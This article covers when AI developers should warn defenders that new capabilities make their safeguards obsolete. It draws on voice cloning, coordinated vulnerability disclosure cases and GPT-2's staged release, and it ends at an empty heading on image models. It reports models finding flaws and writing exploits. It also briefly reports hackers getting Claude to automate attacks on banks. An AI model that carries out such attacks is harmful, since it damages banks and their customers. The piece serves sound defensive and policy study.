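# When AI developers should warn others that their defenses are about to fail

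## What it means for a defense to become obsolete, and what a warning can contain

In AI governance, advance notice is a warning an AI developer gives the people who rely on a safeguard, before the developer releases a capability that defeats it or before that capability becomes common. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because they can see what a new model does while nobody outside the company can.

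Voice checks in telephone banking are a simple example. The caller speaks a set phrase, software compares it with a voiceprint (a stored measurement of the customer's voice), and if the two match, the caller can move money. Banks have relied on voice checks for more than a decade, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described an unreleased model, Voice Engine, that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and called for phasing out voice checks on bank accounts.

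Imitating a voice has become cheaper, though the bank's software measures voices as well as it ever did and a gifted mimic could perhaps always have fooled it. An obsolete defense is a safeguard that a newly available capability defeats so cheaply that nobody can rely on it any longer. The bank is a defender, which here means anyone who must protect a system or check an identity, including government agencies, software vendors, hospitals and utilities. A head start is the time in which defenders have a capability, or know of it, before attackers have it. The bank has a head start if it hears of the problem before fraudsters can get the same capability.

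### What the developer knows

The narrowest thing a developer can discover is a flaw in one product. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers could write a patch that fixes the bug for everyone who installs it. A warning about a flaw like this should therefore go privately to the maintainers, with all the technical details they need to reproduce it.

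Security researchers have a settled practice for warning about flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed period. During that period, called the embargo, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. This secrecy is meant to prevent a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the provider has had to patch the flaw.

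The voice check is different because the weakness affects a whole class of defenses. No vendor can patch it, since the method relies on the false assumption that only the customer sounds like the customer. Every organization that identifies people by voice shares the weakness, and the developer has no list of them, so the warning has to go out widely. It can still be short, because a bank needs to know that a matching voice no longer proves who is calling, and instructions for cloning a voice would add nothing useful.

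Encryption is a harder case of the same kind. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography each depend on a mathematical problem that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly, and a fast solution would expose every system that uses the method. The intended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption and signature methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Changing the encryption inside millions of devices takes far longer than switching off a telephone check, so a useful warning has to come much earlier.

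A developer may also learn that attackers are about to become more capable in general, not just against a particular product or method. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits (working attack code) twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, it produced 181 exploits. They had not trained the model for this; the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

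Such a rise often makes an assumption about time obsolete. When a vendor publishes a patch, the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Organizations that install patches slowly have had some protection because skilled people needed a while to turn a patch into an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview built one such exploit for Linux in half a day, for under $1,000. An unpatched network has lost the protection of that delay, even though the network itself is no weaker than it was last year.

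Here the warning has to reach nearly everyone and can contain few secrets. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes one from May 2026, when the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and HM Treasury warned firms that frontier models are already more capable at cyber tasks than a skilled human practitioner, and work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. The three bodies asked firms to improve how they handle vulnerabilities, oversee suppliers and recover, but introduced no new rules. General warnings tend to be this broad, which makes them easy to issue, but a recipient who already knew that patching matters may find little new to do.

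One discovery can call for more than one kind of warning. When a model finds thousands of flaws, its developer needs to report each one privately and also tell hospitals and utilities the total, because they will have to install the patches.

### Four choices and five instruments

A developer giving a warning must decide whom to tell, when to tell them, how much to reveal, and whether to delay the model's release. It has five main tools.

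| Instrument | Who learns | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Whoever can fix the product | A flaw in one product | Misses defenders whom the developer cannot identify |
| Government briefing | Agencies and regulators, who can pass it on | A weakness that many sectors share | Adds a step before defenders hear |
| Early access | Chosen defenders, who use the model before others can | A general rise in attackers' ability | Helps only those with the staff to use it |
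| Public statement | Everyone | A class of defense with many unknown users | Attackers read it too |
| Delay | Nobody, unless the developer explains it | Any case in which defenders need time | Lasts only until someone else has the capability |

Whom to tell and how much to reveal are hard to separate, because each new recipient could leak the information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities or flaws to a clearinghouse, which would pass them to those who must act. According to the paper, countermeasures can work only if attackers do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a system that has it. A developer can therefore warn publicly if its model is secure and no equivalent exists elsewhere. If the capability turns up in a model that anyone can already use, attackers are held back only by not knowing about it,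 so the first warnings should be private.

A developer can also reveal only a little. Anthropic kept some bug reports secret but published cryptographic fingerprints of them, so that it could later prove it had the reports at the time.

The useful measure for timing is the gap between the first model with a capability and the wide spread of that capability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". Toner observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Defenders get more time if someone slows the spread of the capability or forecasts it sooner. But an early forecast is more likely to be wrong, because a developer halfway through training knows less about its model than it will after testing. A bank that replaces its voice check because of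 a mistaken forecast has wasted the money.

A developer can delay full access to a model without withholding it altogether. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available to more people or in stronger versions over time. This works only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot withdraw it if a problem appears.

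Early access gives defenders more than information. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops this idea as "differential access", the deliberate shaping of access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain the advantage. It proposes three levels. The developer promotes wide use of low-risk capabilities, manages access to riskier ones through identity checks and priority for certain defenders, and denies access to the most dangerous by default, admitting only a select few. Each step toward restriction keeps out more attackers but also leaves more defenders without help. One partial answer is to favor defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security contractors. For example, a bank without access to the model can still benefit if the company that writes its software has access.

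### Changing the model, or helping society cope with it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI, and the distinction shows where a warning belongs. The paper traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm occurs, and wider effects follow. "Capability-modifying" measures target the first two steps by changing what a model can do or who can use it, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests or by filtering its output. Adaptation measures target the later steps and aim to reduce the damage, given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

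Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, defence keeps the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For the bank, avoidance would be a credible threat of prosecution for voice fraud, defence would be replacing the voice check with another proof of identity, and remedy would be refunding customers who lost money.

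The developer can do little of this on the bank's behalf, but it can start the process sooner. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, looks for responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. Early information makes the assessment more accurate and leaves more time for the other steps. They give the example of two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

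Advance notice is therefore a contribution to adaptation, while delay and staged release are capability-modifying, since they change who has the model and when. The two approaches still depend on each other. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but a delay does not help the bank if nobody warns it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm as one factor in how much risk from an open-weight release is acceptable. By that reasoning, a developer that helps banks abandon voice checks can also responsibly release its voice model sooner.

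### Whether the developer owes anyone a warning

The case for a duty to warn begins with the developer's ability to discover the problem before the bank does. The bank's own records don't show it, because no one has called with a cloned voice yet, but the developer can find it by testing its model. New capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go unnoticed for some time, so a duty to warn does little unless developers also have some duty to test for them.

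The developer also creates the risk, or at least brings it nearer. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, has likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The law offers two parallels. Under negligence law, Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The California *Tarasoff* ruling, which Lawfare also discusses, required therapists to protect identifiable people from a dangerous patient. In that case, knowing of the danger was enough to create the duty, even though the therapist had not caused it.

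Finally, a warning can take little effort. OpenAI's advice about bank accounts took up one line of a web page. Warning about a class of defense takes less work than reporting flaws in individual products, where the developer has to check every report before sending it. Anthropic hired outside security contractors to check its reports by hand.

One argument against a duty to warn is that others will probably soon have the same capability. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020; two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that withholding voice cloning technology would not stop some bad actor from releasing it. Holmes reports in *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* that hackers began automating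 attacks on banks with AI models only months after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement. This is a serious argument against long delays. If equivalent models are already available, one more release has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk existing technology already poses. The argument is much weaker against warning the bank, because the bank most needs to hear about capabilities that will soon be widely available.

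A second objection is that attackers learn from warnings. How much they learn depends on the detail. A fraudster gains little from reading that voice checks are unsafe, but a full description of an unpatched flaw is close to a set of instructions. Even if a developer announces only that a model can do something new, other developers and hostile governments still learn that it is possible and worth attempting.

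The hardest objection is that the recipients may be unable to act. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that many defenders lack the money and expertise to use AI security tools, and that schools and hospitals already face daily ransomware attacks, which lock an organization's files until it pays. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, though Anthropic's own checking accounted for part of the delay. Toner, who favors using the buffer, accepts that it may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already widespread much better at hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats resilience as work for companies, governments and others at the same time, and a warning without the rest of that work may alert attackers while defenses stay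 the same. A small hospital with no security staff gains very little from learning that attackers have become faster, whereas a bank with a second way of identifying callers can switch off its voice check.

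## How software security handles the same problem: coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to tell people that something protecting them is broken. Their answer, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is the closest AI developers have to a ready-made procedure. It works best when one researcher finds a flaw in one company's product. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told a US Senate committee that this two-party version is "largely a solved problem", but that disclosure involving many companies is not. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that had spent 30 years passing reports of flaws from finders to vendors.

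### From report to patch

The person who finds a flaw first reports it to whoever maintains the software. The vendor's security staff reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. Engineers then write a fix and test it, since a bad fix can break the product or leave part of the flaw open. The vendor has a deadline for all of this work. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it and the finder publishes the technical details. Users are no safer until they install the update, which often takes a long time. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite evidence that companies can take more than six months to get a patch onto 90% of their machines.

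Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, publishes its disclosure rules. A vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw the team reports. If it releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. Otherwise the team publishes the details on day 90. A vendor that commits to finishing within two weeks of the deadline can get a 14-day extension, but the team still publishes by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

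The team publishes the details of fixed flaws, although this may seem to help attackers. It reasons that attackers study patches and work out the flaws anyway, while most defenders don't have time to do the same and want to know what they are facing.

In 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of each report, which vendor received it, which product has the flaw and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass from one vendor to another before it reaches anyone's device, and the trial is meant to speed up that process. The announcement gives no technical detail, and an AI developer could announce a new capability in the same way.

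### Why there is a deadline, and why it is 90 days

For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Secrecy also protected users less than it seemed to, because attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline because it considered that ambitious but achievable, and had no more precise basis for the number. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days.

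By July 2025, vendors had missed the deadline set by Google's Project Zero on only 95 of 2,131 flaws. One vendor responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team has extended the deadline in about ten cases, because, as Willis (2020) put it, deadlines should apply "without fear or favour". However, these are Google's figures about its own policy, and the team acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before reports that carry no deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying work on other researchers' reports.

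Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, gave the case for a deadline a mathematical form. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period *T*, after which the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses the day *τ* on which it releases a patch. In simplified notation, the vendor minimizes

*C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*)

where *C* is the cost of developing the patch, which rises the more the vendor hurries, *L* is what users lose to attackers, and *λ* is the share of those losses that the vendor feels, for instance through lost sales. Society bears the whole of *C* + *L*. Since *λ* is less than one, a vendor left to itself patches later than society would like. Publication makes each further day without a patch more costly, so a shorter *T* gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

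An example with invented numbers shows why the best deadline lies between the extremes. Suppose users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may already know it, and $10,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor's own cost is a fifth of these losses, and a patch costs $2 million divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it.

| Policy | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
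|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | Day 100 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Deadline of 45 days | Day 45 | $44,000 | $45,000 | $89,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 32 | $63,000 | $316,000 | $379,000 |

Immediate publication gets the fastest patch but does the most harm, because users are exposed for the whole month. Arora and colleagues also extended the model to users who can protect themselves without a patch. Such users are a reason for a shorter protected period, because earlier publication lets them act. A bank with a second way of identifying callers is in the same position as these users.

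### The DNS flaw of 2008

The model has a single vendor, but a flaw that the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found in early 2008 involved far more. It was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant false answers in the servers that do this translation and so send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. Because the flaw was in a design that DNS products shared, if one vendor had patched early, attackers could have learned from its patch how to attack the other vendors' customers.

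MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, whose nonprofit supported the most common DNS software. Vixie told him never to repeat over an unsecured phone what he had just said. On March 31, 16 experts and vendors met at a Microsoft office in Redmond, many still not knowing why, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, We Have a Problem*. CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors. According to CERT's case study, *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), it first sent a survey without details to find out who had written their own DNS software, then sent the technical explanation.

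The vendors released their patches together on July 8. They had chosen a fix that hid the exact nature of the flaw, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about it for 30 days, after which he would explain it at a conference.

The details stayed secret for only 13 of those days. Administrators had to decide whether to alter a critical system without knowing why the change was needed, and well-known researchers publicly doubted that the flaw was serious. Kaminsky briefed two of them by phone to win them over. On July 21, after another researcher published a guess about the flaw, Matasano Security, where one of the two worked, posted a full explanation on its website. Matasano quickly took it down, but copies had already spread. In a mailing-list message that day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008) noted that Matasano knew of the flaw from calls with Kaminsky and may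 have posted the explanation by accident.

Attack code was public two days later, and by July 30 there were confirmed attacks. Faber used network traffic to estimate how many machines still lacked the fix. Among home users, the unpatched share fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. Among a group of servers, it started at 62%, fell by only about ten points in the first week, and was still a quarter after a month. Faber concluded that the long private phase before the patch had added minimal risk, while the leak caused attacks before patching was complete.

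The embargo among some 150 vendors had held for over three months, but the request that everyone else install a patch on trust failed. A warning with too little detail invites doubt, and in this case the company that leaked the details had received them through the effort to answer the doubters.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in the design of almost all modern processors. They let one program infer data that another holds in memory, including passwords and encryption keys, which is especially dangerous on cloud servers that many customers share. Google's researchers and several outside groups discovered the flaws independently. Chip makers learned of them in June 2017, and Google's Project Zero, after consulting the companies, set an embargo on public disclosure that was to end on January 9, 2018. The embargo lasted 216 days instead of the usual 90.

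The chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm had to know, as did the makers of operating systems, because the repair needed changes to both chips and operating systems. The choice of who else to tell looked odd. Intel told a small group of customers that included the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo but not the US Department of Homeland Security, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Huawei knew too. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Arm told some customers within ten days but no government officials. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, Senator John Thune says that only IBM reported contacting the US government before publication. Intel said it had planned to brief the government but the news broke first.

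Smaller companies also fared badly. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* recounts that the team behind FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December and could not tell its users when patches would arrive. CERT/CC, which had coordinated the DNS case, learned of the flaws when the public did.

Linux developers work in the open, so their repair work gave the secret away. Willison (2018) quotes an outsider who recognized the changes as "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". The Register published a story, and the companies went public on January 3, six days earlier than planned. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the companies defended the process as standard industry practice.

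Some of the fixes caused new problems. A Windows update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting, and the first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) says that late notice raises the risk for companies that must test patches extensively before applying them.

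Manion still called the process "reasonably successful", because large providers had protected many users at once, but thought the companies had gone too far in trying to prevent leaks. Manion advised following the supply chain by telling those who make the faulty component first, then those who build on it, and in rare cases the operators of critical infrastructure and government response teams. Notifying more organizations requires a shorter embargo, though over tens of thousands of cases CERT/CC knew of only a few leaks by organizations it had notified.

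Choosing which governments to tell is harder, since a government may be a customer, a regulator and a possible attacker. Through one of its programs, Microsoft tells selected governments about flaws five days before publication. In this case the flaws became public six days early, so that notice would have come a day too late.

The DNS embargo covered more organizations than the processor embargo did, yet it held until the patch was ready. It was also half as long, and its patch revealed less about the flaw. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences explains the outcome, but they offer little support for relying on a small group to keep an embargo.

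### SHA-1, which nobody could patch

Both embargoes ended with a fix to install. The retirement of SHA-1 is closer to the problem AI developers face, because an entire defense gradually became insecure. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to produce two files with the same fingerprint. Digital signatures depend on this because software signs the fingerprint, not the file. If a harmless file and a harmful one have the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. The only remedy was for every program that used SHA-1 to switch to another hash function.

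In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a way to find a SHA-1 collision, two different inputs with the same hash, in about 2<sup>69</sup> steps instead of the expected 2<sup>80</sup>. This was about 2,000 times less work but still too much for anyone to carry out, so the warning came before the attack was practical. The following year the US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. It later extended the deadline for new signatures to the end of 2013.

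Websites took longer. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, stopped issuing ordinary SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then had to allow an exception for a payment company whose terminals could not handle the replacement. The main browsers began rejecting SHA-1 certificates in early 2017. On February 23 of that year, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, the first real collision. SHA-1's users had by then had twelve years of warning, and Google held back the code for another 90 days, in line with its disclosure policy. NIST has since set a deadline of the end of 2030 for abandoning SHA-1 completely.

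Most of the web had switched by the time an attack existed, so the early warning worked. Few website owners acted on cryptographic theory alone, but they could not ignore a date after which browsers would turn their visitors away. Nobody, except perhaps its regulator, has that kind of power over a telephone bank.

### Whether people act on a warning

When nobody can force a change, a warning has to persuade people to make it. Researchers have tested how well warnings do this, beginning with Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that many websites use for encryption. The flaw exposed parts of a server's memory to outsiders. It became public on April 7, 2014, and nearly all the most prominent sites patched it within a day. Attempts to exploit it began in under 22 hours.

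On April 24 a team of university researchers scanned the internet and still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They set aside embedded devices, whose owners often had no way to patch, and looked up the published complaints address for the rest. This gave them 4,648 contacts. On April 28 they emailed a randomly chosen half, sending each contact a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to instructions. The other half was the control group and got the same email on May 7.

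After a day, 20.6% of the notified contacts had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of the control group. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had raised the rate by 47%. The control group caught up after receiving its own emails, and both groups leveled off at around 57%.

Because the split was random, the difference is good evidence that the emails worked. The measure was generous, however, since a contact counted as patching if it had fixed a single machine. Heartbleed was also already world news, and all 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had known of it and had already done some of the work. For them, the useful part of the email was the list of machines they had missed. Operators were worse at the less obvious step of replacing certificates that the flaw might have compromised. Only 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable did so, and 14% of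 those kept using the same secret key.

Less famous problems get a weaker response. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about problems such as industrial control systems left exposed to the internet, and compared these parties with a control group. Detailed emails sent directly to the network's listed contact worked better than any other method tested, including messages sent through national response teams. But most recipients did nothing, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and reminders had no effect.

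*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) had more success with national response teams. The study notified 168 of them about a weakness in DNS servers and linked to a website where each team could compare its country with others. Over three campaigns that began in 2017, the number of vulnerable domains fell by 97.96% and the number of vulnerable name servers by 53.59%, though some of these would have disappeared anyway over so long a period. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) compared emails and paper letters against an unnotified control group and found that letters were more effective.

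Vendors also respond unevenly, although fixing flaws is their job. Lbath and colleagues compared programs that report flaws to outside maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in carefully selected reports, but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programs differ in age and in the kinds of flaws they find, so the way flaws were reported may not fully explain the gap.

### Faster discovery and faster exploits

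A 90-day embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, or roughly 1.4% over 90 days.

Many people who handle reports no longer believe the rate is as low as 5.7%. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the person who reports a flaw is probably not the only one to have spotted it. Another researcher describes "a wave of duplicate reports within days" in Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*. In spring 2026, a maintainer on an open-source security mailing list reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during embargoes, and another participant suggested treating any flaw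 found this way as already public. ROI AI (2026) disagreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, because it had reported a dozen or so flaws to one large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. These accounts are anecdotal, though they come from people well placed to notice, and they don't provide a new rate.

The best deadline is shorter when rediscovery is more common. In the invented example above, if more rediscovery raises losses during the secret period from $1,000 to $4,000 a day, the best deadline falls from 45 days to about 32.

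The time from patch to exploit has also shrunk, at least in demonstrations. Anand used AI tools to build a working exploit from a published patch for React, a popular web framework, in 30 minutes. This weakens one of Project Zero's main arguments. Critics had long objected that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users, and the team replied that publication changes little because turning its reports into real attacks takes so much skill and work. That reply was reasonable in 2019, but AI is reducing the skill and work required.

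Public records do not yet show the effect. The number of newly published vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Yet when Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 Zero Day Initiative cases, they found that the median time from report to fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. For flaws that attackers used, the median gap between publication and official confirmation of an attack was two to five days every year since 2022. The share confirmed on or before the day of publication showed no trend either. Attackers may not be using these tools at scale, or defenders may be keeping pace with a much larger load, but the records do not show which.

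Faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten the usual 90-day disclosure period, but a maintainer with twice as many reports and no more staff needs a longer one. If maintainers cannot meet a shorter deadline, more flaws will become public before they are fixed.

### What disclosure depends on

Coordinated disclosure works when someone can fix the flaw, the finder knows who that is, and other people are slow to find it. With a dangerous AI capability, often no one can fix the flaw. A software embargo naturally ends once a patch exists and users have had time to install it, because publishing is then much safer. A voice check never reaches that point, so the developer has to choose an end date on other grounds. For SHA-1, standards bodies and browser makers set the dates by which defenders had to stop using it.

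Finding the right recipient is harder too. CERT/CC could locate 150 makers of DNS software by asking around a fairly small industry, but a developer cannot find every user of voice checks that way. Companies that sell the checks can pass on a warning, but each bank must still decide to stop using them. This leaves the decision to operators, who mostly ignored emails from Li and colleagues. Finding the right recipient is easier when the warning is about a general rise in attackers' ability, because software vendors can act on their customers' behalf.

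A capability is rediscovered when another developer builds a model that has it, which tends to happen quickly. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models could find and confirm software flaws without human help about ten months after the first system could. On one test of exploit writing, an open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview four months after selected partners got access to Mythos Preview. Four months is long enough for a 90-day deadline, but some defenses take much longer to replace. In 2016, some payment terminals still needed SHA-1 even though there had been eleven years to replace it.

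## Staged release of text and image models, and forged identity documents

AI developers began borrowing disclosure practices from software security in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". According to Hugh Zhang's essay *OpenAI* in The Gradient, no AI lab had previously withheld its work on safety grounds.

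### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It released four versions over nine months, from the one with the fewest parameters (the values that training adjusts) to the one with the most.

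| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* summarizes a Cornell University survey in which readers scored text from the largest version of GPT-2 as barely more believable than text from the version before it. This result made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version.

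*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model but hoped that fewer would do so at first. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

Four academic groups got the larger versions of GPT-2 early. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's output. Cornell researchers tested whether the model could fool readers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism further trained copies of the model on four kinds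 of extremist writing, and each copy could then produce consistent propaganda.

In May, OpenAI also published a large collection of text from all four versions of the model, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could build detectors in advance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, reports that a simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest version, which OpenAI still considered too low to rely on alone.

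OpenAI watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and well-funded criminal groups are much harder to observe. They also wrote that OpenAI would have to alert "affected stakeholders" if it found real misuse, but that the right rules for such alerts remained an open question.

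### Was the caution excessive?

Many machine-learning researchers saw the delay as a bid for publicity, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes the researcher Zachary Lipton, who called the results "interesting but not surprising" and thought any of dozens of labs could have produced them within a month or two.

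Zhang argued more generally that restricting access may be the only protection against a physical weapon, but a tool for deception loses most of its power once people know about it. The essay's example was Photoshop, which did little lasting damage because everyone learned that photographs can be faked. Zhang also thought OpenAI's samples were too incoherent to misuse, but the essay carries a correction because it had linked to the wrong samples. The right ones were much closer to the stories OpenAI had showcased. If a delay was necessary, Zhang wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date, which would have made the delay more like a software embargo.

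The awareness argument applies better to a reader deciding whether to trust an article than to a bank's software, because public skepticism doesn't change how the software checks identity documents.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, was undecided about delaying GPT-2's release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) compared releasing such a tool without warning to a zero-day. Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would take about a month and $50,000 of computing, or perhaps twice that with mistakes, so he expected a delay to give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But a foreign government trying to sway an election could easily pay that much, and the delay would also keep the model from people who might use it to build defenses.

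By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One group, partly to show that it could, published a similar model before OpenAI released its own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because some people who could have published copies agreed not to. When the full model came out on November 5, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

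Willison (2026) quotes figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that show how easy GPT-2 has become to surpass. Training it originally cost about $43,000, and Karpathy can now train a higher-scoring model in about three hours for $73.

In 2025 OpenAI published a post that treated its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as out of proportion to the model's power, and blamed an assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later left the company, replied that the assumption had played no part in that caution and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He was more worried about the burden of proof, because developers who act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger will keep releasing models until the damage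 is visible.

The critics were probably right about the size of the danger. People could use the 774-million version for more than two months before the full release, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse. That does not make the delay a mistake, because nobody knew the outcome in February and waiting did little harm compared with the value of what the partners learned. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who also worked at OpenAI at the time. Clark argues that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. This is a problem for anyone issuing a warning, because a defender deciding when to spend money mostly needs to know the date.

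### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

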